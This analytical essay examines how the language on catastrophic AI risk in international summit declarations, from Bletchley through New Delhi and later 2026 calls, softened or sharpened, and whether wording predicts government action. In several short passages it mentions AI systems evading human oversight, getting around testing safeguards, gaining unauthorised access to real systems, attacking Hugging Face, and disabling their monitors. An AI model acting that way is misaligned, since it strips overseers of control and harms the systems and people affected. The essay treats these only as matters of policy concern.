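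A new government that denies the risk is being inconsistent with the state's earlier endorsement, and opponents can quote the Declaration and ask what the government has learned since. Something similar happened in France, which had endorsed the Bletchley sentence. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy preparing the Paris summit, later called catastrophic risks "science fiction". She was giving her opinion, and France had not formally withdrawn anything. No other endorser seems to have accused France of breaking its word, and the Declaration's wording would have given them no grounds to.

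If the new government also stops cooperating, it falls short of the resolution, as the first country does. As long as it only issues the denial, it will probably be criticized more than a country that has quietly done nothing, even though only the inactive country has failed to do what it said it would.

### What governments did after Bletchley

A non-binding declaration can still affect what people do. Other governments come to expect the states that endorsed it to act in line with it, and officials seeking money for a project can point to a line their prime minister accepted. Later negotiators can cite it instead of starting again. All three effects are visible in the two years after Bletchley, though some more clearly than others.

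The expectations set by the declarations worked best for arranging further meetings. The governments at Bletchley looked forward "to meeting again in 2024", and they met in Seoul six months later, where the leaders looked forward to the next summit, in France. The ministers at Seoul also wanted the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and it came out in time, in January 2025. The pattern was already weaker in Paris, where the participants listed several coming events, including a summit in Kigali, but not one in New Delhi. India held its summit anyway. None of the summits after Bletchley had "safety" in its name, although the governments there had expected "future international AI Safety Summits".

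The scientific report now called the International AI Safety Report is probably the most substantial result of the Bletchley summit, but the Declaration doesn't mention it. The British government announced it separately, on the second day of the summit, and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About thirty countries, including China, then nominated experts to advise on it. The Declaration gave them a reason to take part, because they had just put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks on their joint agenda. At Seoul the ministers used the firm verb "resolve" when they promised to support future reports, and they did support the second edition, which came out in 2026.

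The Declaration's line about "developing relevant public sector capability" was the useful one for the safety institutes. An official in Tokyo or Singapore who wanted a team to test AI models could say that the government had already agreed such teams were needed. By May 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had an institute, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The British institute had £100 million in initial funding.

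The title of that press release overstates what the leaders at Seoul had agreed. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they "articulate our shared ambition to develop an international network", which is a very weak form of promise. Yet the network met six months later and presented joint test results. The ministers' "plan" for thresholds was somewhat firmer, but governments have still not agreed on any.

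The verb in a declaration is a poor guide to what governments will do. A better guide may be whether somebody already has the staff and money for the job and can do it without settling a political dispute. The institutes already existed and could start comparing tests immediately, whereas a common threshold first needed a political agreement.

Governments have cited the Declaration too, if only to place their next text in a series. The leaders at Seoul built on "the work laid out" at Bletchley, and the participants in Paris commended the summit. A more serious use would be in interpreting treaties. Fife mentions that a non-binding agreement can count as later practice when lawyers interpret an existing treaty. An earlier text can also help them interpret a later treaty. If the Bletchley governments concluded a treaty on "catastrophic" AI risks without defining the word, a tribunal might consult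 the Declaration to see how they had used it before, though it would learn little because the Declaration doesn't define the word either.

### Would it have happened anyway?

All this might have happened without the Declaration, and for the first two institutes the dates support that view. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce that had received its £100 million months before the summit. Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the day the Declaration was published, so her officials must have planned it earlier. The G7 had issued its own code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Declaration. Governments able to act on frontier AI already had it on their agendas.

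Japan and Singapore set up their institutes after the Bletchley summit, but the timing doesn't show that they acted because of it. They could have been copying the British and American institutes, and would have had the same reason to do so if the governments at Bletchley had published nothing. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit and so had reason to think it had mattered, saw it differently. In the UK government's press release on the network, he said that Britain had launched the first institute at Bletchley and that "numerous countries followed suit".

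The objection is weaker for things that no country could do alone. A scientific report with advisers from both the United States and China needs an occasion for both governments to agree to it, and there were few such occasions in late 2023. Regular summits need one too. Even so, the meeting probably mattered more than the document. The British government could have gathered everyone at Bletchley, commissioned the report and invited them to Seoul without mentioning catastrophic harm. The Declaration added a public record that the governments considered the danger real enough to study together, which made it a little awkward for any of them to drop out in the first year.

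That awkwardness doesn't seem to have lasted. In 2025 the new American administration removed "safety" from its institute's name. The Declaration gave other endorsers no basis to object, because its phrase "relevant public sector capability" lets each country decide the name, size and purpose of such a body.

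## Did the language soften, and does it matter?

The table compares the texts governments endorsed at the four summits and adds the promises companies made at Seoul. Its verbs come only from passages about danger, so it leaves out firm verbs about access to AI or support for small firms.

| Summit text | Strongest term for harm or danger | Dangers named | Strongest verb attached to them | Endorsers |
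|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "catastrophic" | Misuse, issues of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | "resolve" to cooperate | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders), 21 May 2024 | "risks" | None in particular | "recognize" | 10 countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | "intolerable" | None | "commit" not to develop or deploy | 16 companies, later 20 |
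| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | "severe" | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | "plan" to identify thresholds | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | "risks" | Threats to information integrity | "will keep addressing" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None ("security aspects") | None | "recognize" the importance of security | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

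The companies' New Delhi commitments have no row because they concern data on how people use AI and tests in more languages.

The column of harm words shows a steady decline from "catastrophic" to nothing only if the Seoul leaders' declaration is left out. The leaders wrote less about danger than their ministers did a day later, although all ten of their countries also endorsed the ministers' statement. The verbs don't weaken steadily either, since "will" in Paris is firmer than "plan" at Seoul.

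### Less said and less promised

Governments can soften a declaration by saying less about a danger or by promising to do less about it, and they can do one without the other. For example, one declaration could note with concern that AI could kill millions of people, but promise nothing. Another could bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an outside laboratory has tested it, without describing the danger at all. A search for alarming words would find none in the second declaration, even though it makes the stronger commitment.

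The Seoul ministers used a milder adjective and a weaker verb than the Bletchley governments, but they applied the verb to something definite, namely thresholds. Critics can point out that the thresholds never appeared. It is much harder to show that the Bletchley governments failed to "intensify" their cooperation. The Paris participants said less and also promised less, because the draft no longer included monitoring of companies' commitments. They kept a firm verb only for information integrity.

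People who think these changes matter usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The summit texts came to say less about catastrophe.
2. The texts show what governments jointly believe.
3. Weaker wording brings or reveals weaker action.

Therefore, governments have come to take catastrophic risks from AI less seriously and will do less about them.

Putting the word "catastrophic" back into the declarations would help if weaker wording leads to weaker action, but not if the wording only reflects a loss of interest that has other causes.

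### Milder words and more exact claims

Governments stopped writing about catastrophe after Bletchley. Eighteen countries endorsed all four texts (Bletchley, Seoul ministerial, Paris and New Delhi), so the change cannot be due only to new countries joining.

The ministers at Seoul used milder language than the governments at Bletchley, but they did not necessarily say less. Bletchley warned in general terms of the potential for "catastrophic" harm, while Seoul described particular risks as "severe" and gave conditions under which they could arise. A milder warning can tell readers more when it identifies a specific danger and what could cause it, because they can then check whether that cause is being addressed.

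The Bletchley sentence warns of catastrophic harm in general terms. The ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit names specific risks, including models that help with chemical and biological weapons or evade human oversight. It also adds the condition "without appropriate mitigations", which limits the warning to models without adequate safeguards. The statement was specific enough for MLex (2024), a news service on regulation, to report the same day that a severe risk includes a model developing ways to evade human oversight.

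The exact wording allowed a government to endorse the ministers' statement while believing that AI will never kill more than a few hundred people at once, because a severe risk need not be a catastrophic one. Strictly, then, the governments already said less about catastrophe at Seoul, though they said more about dangerous AI. The broader measure is more useful to anyone who has to prepare for the danger, since a laboratory can't work out what to test from an adjective.

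Between May 2024 and February 2025, the adjective disappeared, along with the references to weapons, evasion of oversight and thresholds, and the Paris text added nothing comparable in their place. This was the largest drop in the series, and it happened between two summits attended by most of the same governments. The argument that the language softened can still rest on this drop, even if one concedes that it did not soften in Seoul.

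### The same dangers in other international texts

The language developed differently in government texts outside the four summits. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers asks companies to check whether their models could help with weapons of mass destruction, have offensive cyber capabilities or copy themselves. It also mentions chain reactions whose effects could reach an entire city, which comes closer to defining the scale of harm than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

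In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Six months later, in the Global Digital Compact, UN members acknowledged new risks for humanity from emerging technologies in general. The Guardian had wrongly attributed the same word, "humanity", to the Bletchley Declaration. The Compact does not single out frontier AI at that point or say how large the risks are.

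The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 discuss loss of control at length, but experts wrote them, and governments did not have to agree to each sentence. The same applies to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covers AI safety and the "risks from loss of human control", according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

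Governments also returned to the subject that day. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint text at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries endorsed it at launch, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

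The Call for Control, which has fewer than 250 words, says that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". It keeps "serious" from Bletchley's "serious, even catastrophic" but drops "catastrophic". However, it goes further than Bletchley by describing events as well as possibilities. It says that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It calls for mandatory tests before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

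The leaders' text thus brought back the thresholds from Seoul, still without a number. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the text is not binding and does not specify any technical threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first endorsers.

France then led its own text. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a video conference with about fifty participants, some of whom endorsed the "Paris Call", which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Despite the name, it is separate from the Paris Statement of 2025. The declaration calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also names misalignment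 and growing autonomy, "including loss of control", a phrase no government had accepted in a summit text.

The first endorsers of the Paris Call were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and a few civil society groups. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the conference, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but their countries were not on the first list. China, Google and Meta were not on it either, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted.

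António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the gravest language of the year. In September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he cited developers' own warnings of potential existential risks (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)).

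Guterres needed nobody's consent to use the word "existential". The twenty governments behind the Call for Control settled on "serious", and the ninety in New Delhi on "security aspects". At Bletchley, too, participants in a roundtable spoke of existential threats and the governments did not. This suggests that the strength of the language depends partly on how many people have to agree to it, which makes it hard to infer the governments' beliefs from a joint text.

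### What a joint text reveals about belief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, read the Bletchley Declaration as evidence of what governments believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that it showed an "international consensus" that frontier AI carries significant risks, with the potential for catastrophic harms if developers do not make safety a priority. This is a fair reading of what the governments wrote, since each of them had a chance to object to the sentence and did not.

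The governments in New Delhi may still have believed in the danger even though they left it out. Every endorser has to consent to each sentence in a joint text, so one determined objection may be enough to keep a sentence out.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each endorser has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sentence on catastrophic harm, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95^29, or about 23 per cent, for Bletchley's 29 endorsers, and 0.95^92, or slightly less than 1 per cent, for New Delhi's 92. The larger group would almost certainly publish a text without the sentence, even though its governments are just as worried.

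Governments do not decide independently. Many follow their allies, and a host can press for a phrase, as Sunak did, or invite only governments likely to accept it. The calculation still shows that a host seeking ninety signatories will usually have to accept a weaker text than one seeking thirty.

But group size cannot explain everything. The leaders' group at Seoul was the smallest, with eleven endorsers, most of them close allies, yet it wrote less about danger than the 29 at Bletchley. The UN General Assembly, with 193 members, accepted the word "safe" in 2024, but the participants in New Delhi never used it. The hosts' choices or the politics of the moment must explain both differences. "AI safety" had become a contentious phrase by 2026, as the renaming of the "AI Safety Commons" suggests.

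The Call for Control is a better test of what it means when a declaration leaves out risk, because many of the same governments were involved. Sixteen of its first twenty countries are on the AI Impact Summit's list of endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration. They endorsed a text without the word "risk" in February 2026, and seven months later their leaders or foreign ministers were warning of "serious risks" and asking for mandatory tests.

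Nine of the sixteen, including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, had also endorsed the Bletchley warning of catastrophe in 2023. Most of these nine probably thought frontier AI dangerous throughout, but did not think the point worth a quarrel with their Indian hosts in February 2026. It would be strange if all nine had stopped believing in the danger by then and started again by September. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and the leaders plainly had such incidents in mind, so some of the sixteen may simply have changed their minds after February.

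The silence about catastrophic harm is poor evidence that governments doubt the danger, but fairly good evidence that they give it low priority. A government that considers a danger urgent can refuse to endorse a text that ignores it, or can attach its own statement, as EU member states may when they vote on these texts. Britain gave the neglect of national security as one reason for not joining the Paris Statement, but no government seems to have refused the New Delhi Declaration because it lacked a warning.

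### Whether words and action go together

The New Delhi Declaration's weak wording was a poor guide to what the governments that endorsed it would do next. Its participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the United States later acted in line with that. In September 2026, President Trump brought together a group of executives, who signed an agreement that dealt mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But Germany, Australia and Kenya had endorsed the same sentence, and that month their leaders called for mandatory testing.

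Action also continued independently of the summits. California passed its law on frontier developers in the year of the Paris summit, and the second edition of the international scientific report came out in the month of the New Delhi summit. The network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but its work continued. The endorsers of the Paris Call still want to use the network to make test results comparable between countries.

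The Seoul Ministerial Statement described severe risks more precisely than any other text governments agreed at the summits, but its thresholds led to no action, while weak wording elsewhere did not prevent it.

The best example in favour of the third premise is the clause on monitoring the companies' Seoul promises, which was dropped from the Paris drafts. A minister could have cited that clause when pressing Samsung or Mistral for a safety framework, even if the companies would perhaps have ignored any monitoring.

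With that clause, the governments lost a promise rather than a description of danger. If the Paris Statement had dropped the monitoring and included the Bletchley sentence on catastrophe, it would have expressed more concern without requiring anyone to check anything.

Later governments seem to have found the promises more useful as well. The Paris Call lists earlier efforts it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 and the Call for Control. From the four summits, it lists only the companies' Seoul commitments and omits the Bletchley warning, the most famous sentence in any of the texts.

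The Paris Call uses a stronger verb than governments had attached to AI danger at any summit. The endorsers "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Yet CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

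The complaint has a basis in the wording, because the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized". Where authorities have not established or recognised any, a company can comply strictly without meeting any standard. As a remedy, Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had endorsed the call by then.

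A condition like that would have more effect than any adjective, but it would also test how firm the support is. Guterres said in Bridgetown that only two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI. He presumably meant the United States and China, and neither had endorsed the Paris Call when it came out. France and its partners got stronger wording than India did, but only without the support of the two countries that matter most. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for this, since both companies can keep a promise whether or not the US government makes it too.

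Events probably influenced governments more than the wording of earlier summits did. The Bletchley summit followed months of public warnings from scientists and executives. AI agents attacked Hugging Face after the New Delhi summit and before the Call for Control. If this is right, the texts are a late and rather imprecise record of how worried governments already were, and different wording would not have changed that worry much.

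### A retreat from safety

Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, and Hersey wrote in an MLex headline that the world had left its concerns about AI safety behind there. A better argument for this view than the missing word is that the danger kept developing while the texts changed.

Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control were fairly calm about the systems of 2023. By February 2026, Sam Altman was telling the New Delhi summit that superintelligence might be close. Even a text that repeated the Bletchley sentence word for word would have been out of date compared with what developers were saying about their own products. On this view, the participants in New Delhi had reason to expand the language on catastrophic harm, but they wrote less.

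This argument is strong on Paris and New Delhi, and the events of July 2026 strengthened it. It is weaker on what governments wanted, because it treats the declarations from four meetings with four hosts as if a single author had written them and lost interest. The British government under Sunak and the Indian government under Modi never shared an agenda that either could have retreated from. The texts from autumn 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a steady retreat, though a defender could reply that governments returned to the subject only after an attack had embarrassed them.

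Not all campaigners who fear a catastrophe ask for stronger warnings. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in leaders' speeches at the UN in September, but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). A text that mentioned extinction but changed nothing else would not have satisfied him.

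### A turn to development

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the New Delhi Declaration as a success, judged by its own aims. He told reporters that the world had accepted the aim of democratising AI resources "so AI facilities, services and technology can reach everyone in society" (Millennium Post's *AI for All*). On this view, the early summits focused on the worries of a few rich countries with AI companies, and the later summits corrected that.

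Figures from the Bridgetown summit support part of his case. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents with AI systems, while low-income countries have six (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, drawing on AFP). A government without such a team gains little from endorsing a warning about frontier models, because it can neither test a model nor do much when one fails. Money, computing power and trained staff would protect its citizens better than a warning in a declaration.

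But Gill's figures are about safety. They show that poor countries need help with dangerous AI systems, which is a reason to write about danger and development together. The Call for Control does this briefly. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for trusted evaluation in every region. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa endorsed it. Barbados, a small island state, co-hosted a summit with "AI Safety" in its name. Vaishnaw's argument justifies what the participants in New Delhi added to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why they dropped the references to danger.

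The New Delhi Declaration also doesn't cover the full range of harms that Harris wanted governments to act on in 2023. It has as little about wrongful arrests, deepfakes or biased algorithms as about pandemics, so the focus shifted from harms to benefits rather than from future harms to present ones.

### Vague words and workable ones

A more favourable explanation for the disappearance of "catastrophic" is that officials replaced it with terms they could use. A laboratory can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a nerve agent or tries to switch off the program that monitors it, but not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The ministers at Seoul said they wanted to "focus on actionable items", and the term "severe risks" came with examples, criteria and a plan.

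This account fits Seoul well, and it also fits the Paris Call, whose endorsers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. The repository could include protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The phrase "loss of control" appears in the Call's list of things to evaluate.

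The favourable account explains the change of 2024 but not the larger one of 2025, and it does not fit the Paris Statement or the New Delhi Declaration. "Potential security aspects" is vaguer than "catastrophic harm", and nobody has proposed a test for it. If the aim had been workable language on danger, the ministers' paragraphs from Seoul were available to copy.

Precise terms can also obscure the harm they are meant to help prevent. The word "catastrophic" can remind a team measuring how well a model evades monitoring that the worry is a disaster, and that a score slightly below a threshold is no cause for relief. Governments could have used both vocabularies, since the Bletchley sentence would have fitted easily into the ministers' statement, just before the paragraphs on severe risks.

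### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state and government. According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), the themes are "innovation" and "trust", and the aim is a joint declaration that governments are to develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

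Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants as little regulation as possible and would leave most standards to companies. He told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation and that Switzerland's direct democracy could absorb risks without too many rules. He was talking about AI in general, and direct democracy seems unlikely to absorb a risk like an engineered pandemic. His main goal for the summit is to show that Switzerland is attractive to AI companies, and progress in international cooperation comes second (cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026)).

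Members of all six groups in the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament, have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit, and one of them, Gerhard Andrey, called extreme risks especially urgent (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). They also want verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent (Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*). They are therefore addressing both kinds of softening, by asking the host to say more about the danger and to promise more about it.

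Other negotiations will take place at the same time. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, has asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Mediafax reports that the Bridgetown summit sought common principles that states could adapt to their own systems. It did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Britain intends to make AI a prominent part of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

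Governments that want to write about loss of control will therefore have other places to do it, and the Swiss hosts could reasonably argue that their declaration need not repeat what the UN is already negotiating. That argument would make another omission even harder to interpret. But unlike in New Delhi, the host's own parliamentarians have publicly asked for the subject to be addressed, months in advance, so nobody will be able to say that it did not come up.
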